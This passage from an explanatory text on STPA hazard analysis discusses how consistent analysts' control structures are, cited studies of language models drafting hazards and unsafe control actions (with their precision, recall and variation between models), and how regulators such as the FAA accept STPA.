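If two competent teams drew different control structures for the same shuttle, they might find different dangers. The Rolls-Royce engine control later served as a test of consistency. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, practitioners with standard training consistently found its flaws, while teams using the standard processes overlooked them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the practitioners drew the same control structures. Two teams may find the same danger from different structures, particularly if they disagree only about whether an arrow is a command or feedback.

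*Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives a rough idea of how much a control structure can vary when language models draw it. The tool's developers gave five models the same descriptions of an emergency-braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The tersest model averaged 45 entries for unsafe control actions per system, and the most thorough averaged 183. Because the tool creates four entries for each command, these figures imply structures with about 11 and 46 commands.

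The count varied much less when the same model repeated a test. When the researchers repeated the tests on four of the models, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of the average in 11 of 12 cases, so most of the difference came from the choice of model. The length of the description also mattered. In an analysis of the tool itself, the researchers kept the components the same and changed only the length of the text. Descriptions of 66, 227 and 490 words led to 60, 48 and 80 entries.

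Language models are an imperfect substitute for teams of engineers, who can ask the designers what a description leaves out, and an analysis with more entries is not necessarily better. But the variation is large enough that it is worth having a second analyst draw the structure independently and then comparing the two drawings.

The comparison is difficult because people give the same thing different names. The tool's first version matched items by identifier, and reported complete disagreement when two models used synonyms for the same controllers. A later version divides the number of words two names share by the total number of distinct words in the two names, and counts a score above 0.4 as a match. "Emergency braking supervisor" and "emergency brake controller" share one of five distinct words, so they score 0.2 and would still not match. A method that compares meanings found 43 to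 61 percentage points more matches for some kinds of item, but it might also match two controllers that have similar names but different responsibilities. An analyst should make the final comparison based on what each box is responsible for.

### Language models as assistants

Language models can also draft hazards and unsafe control actions for people to review. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* tried this in 2025 on an assistant that uses a language model to recommend hiking trails. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. With human supervision, it merged the hazards into 50. The researchers report that analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

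Some of the model's hazards were useful, such as the assistant recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others did not fit STPA's definition of a hazard. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard, not a dangerous state. The model also generated 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, and the researchers adapted some of them into a control structure. Analyzing that structure showed that nobody was responsible for making sure an operator regularly checked the dashboard. The researchers judged the potential harms to range from far-fetched to worth addressing, but they reported no error rate and did not have independent experts score the output.

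Other studies do have scores. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations, one that found fewer than half of a model's outputs correct and one that found about half correct. For their own test, they gave GPT-4o the Handbook's control structure for aircraft wheel brakes, together with lists of losses and hazards. People familiar with STPA then judged 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios:

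| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

The 98% is hard to accept because the reviewers marked 22 scenarios about unrelated hazards as correct and useful. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the Handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. One of the 22 scenarios, "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", does not help someone analyse wheel brakes. Only 27 of the 50 loss scenarios, or 54%, were both rated useful and about the aircraft's own hazards.

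The researchers acknowledge that the model's training data may have included the Handbook and that their reviewers may have made mistakes. People drew the control structure, so the score does not measure how well the model would draw one.

These percentages measure *precision*, the share of a model's outputs that are correct. A safety analyst also needs *recall*, the share of the real dangers that the model finds. If a shuttle has 100 unsafe control actions and a model lists 40, all correct, its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%. Reviewers can reject wrong entries on such a list, but checking the list won't show them the 60 actions it omits.

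*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tries to improve both measures. Its method identifies a system's components, combines them systematically with their possible unsafe actions, and uses several independent queries to remove false results. The paper notes that no structured dataset of STPA results exists, so there is no ready reference for measuring recall. Even perfect recall from one document would cover only what that document describes. If the shuttle's description omitted the doors, the model would probably omit them too.

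*Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested in July 2026 whether instructions improve a model's work, using 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations, missing types of unsafe control action and overconfident conclusions. Detailed STPA instructions raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. But the researchers wrote both the instructions and the scoring rules, and no practising safety engineers scored the results independently. The five models in their comparison of conventional systems were also already older models, so newer ones may do better.

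These results support using a model as a second analyst. The shuttle's team could draw its control structure first, then ask a model for missing controllers, commands and feedback. The model's suggestions would then be less likely to limit what the team thinks of, and the engineers would have their own structure to compare them with.

### What standards and regulators accept

A manufacturer that uses STPA still has to satisfy its regulator. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires developers to identify hazards systematically. Raeisdanaei and colleagues quote a passage from the standard that names FMEA and HAZOP as suitable methods, and they suggest STPA as another way to meet the requirement.

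In aviation, Thomas and Van Houdt report that the FAA has no guidance for companies that want to submit a safety case based on STPA, and no sufficiently specific criteria for its staff to review one. Companies also have little incentive to volunteer such an analysis, because it may reveal problems that the required methods would miss and so delay approval. Participants in the review recommended trial programmes, training and the completion of an STPA standard by the standards organisation ASTM. There is at least one precedent in aviation security, where the aircraft manufacturer Embraer successfully proposed STPA as an alternative way to comply with a standard.

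*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that developers of the most capable AI models name their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks, and that those without a method start by trying STPA on a narrow problem. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough to do this in a few weeks. Thomas and Van Houdt say that guiding a team through the analysis, however, typically takes years of experience on large STPA projects. A company could therefore train its own engineers for the trial and hire an experienced facilitator to review the control structure before the engineers analyse its commands.
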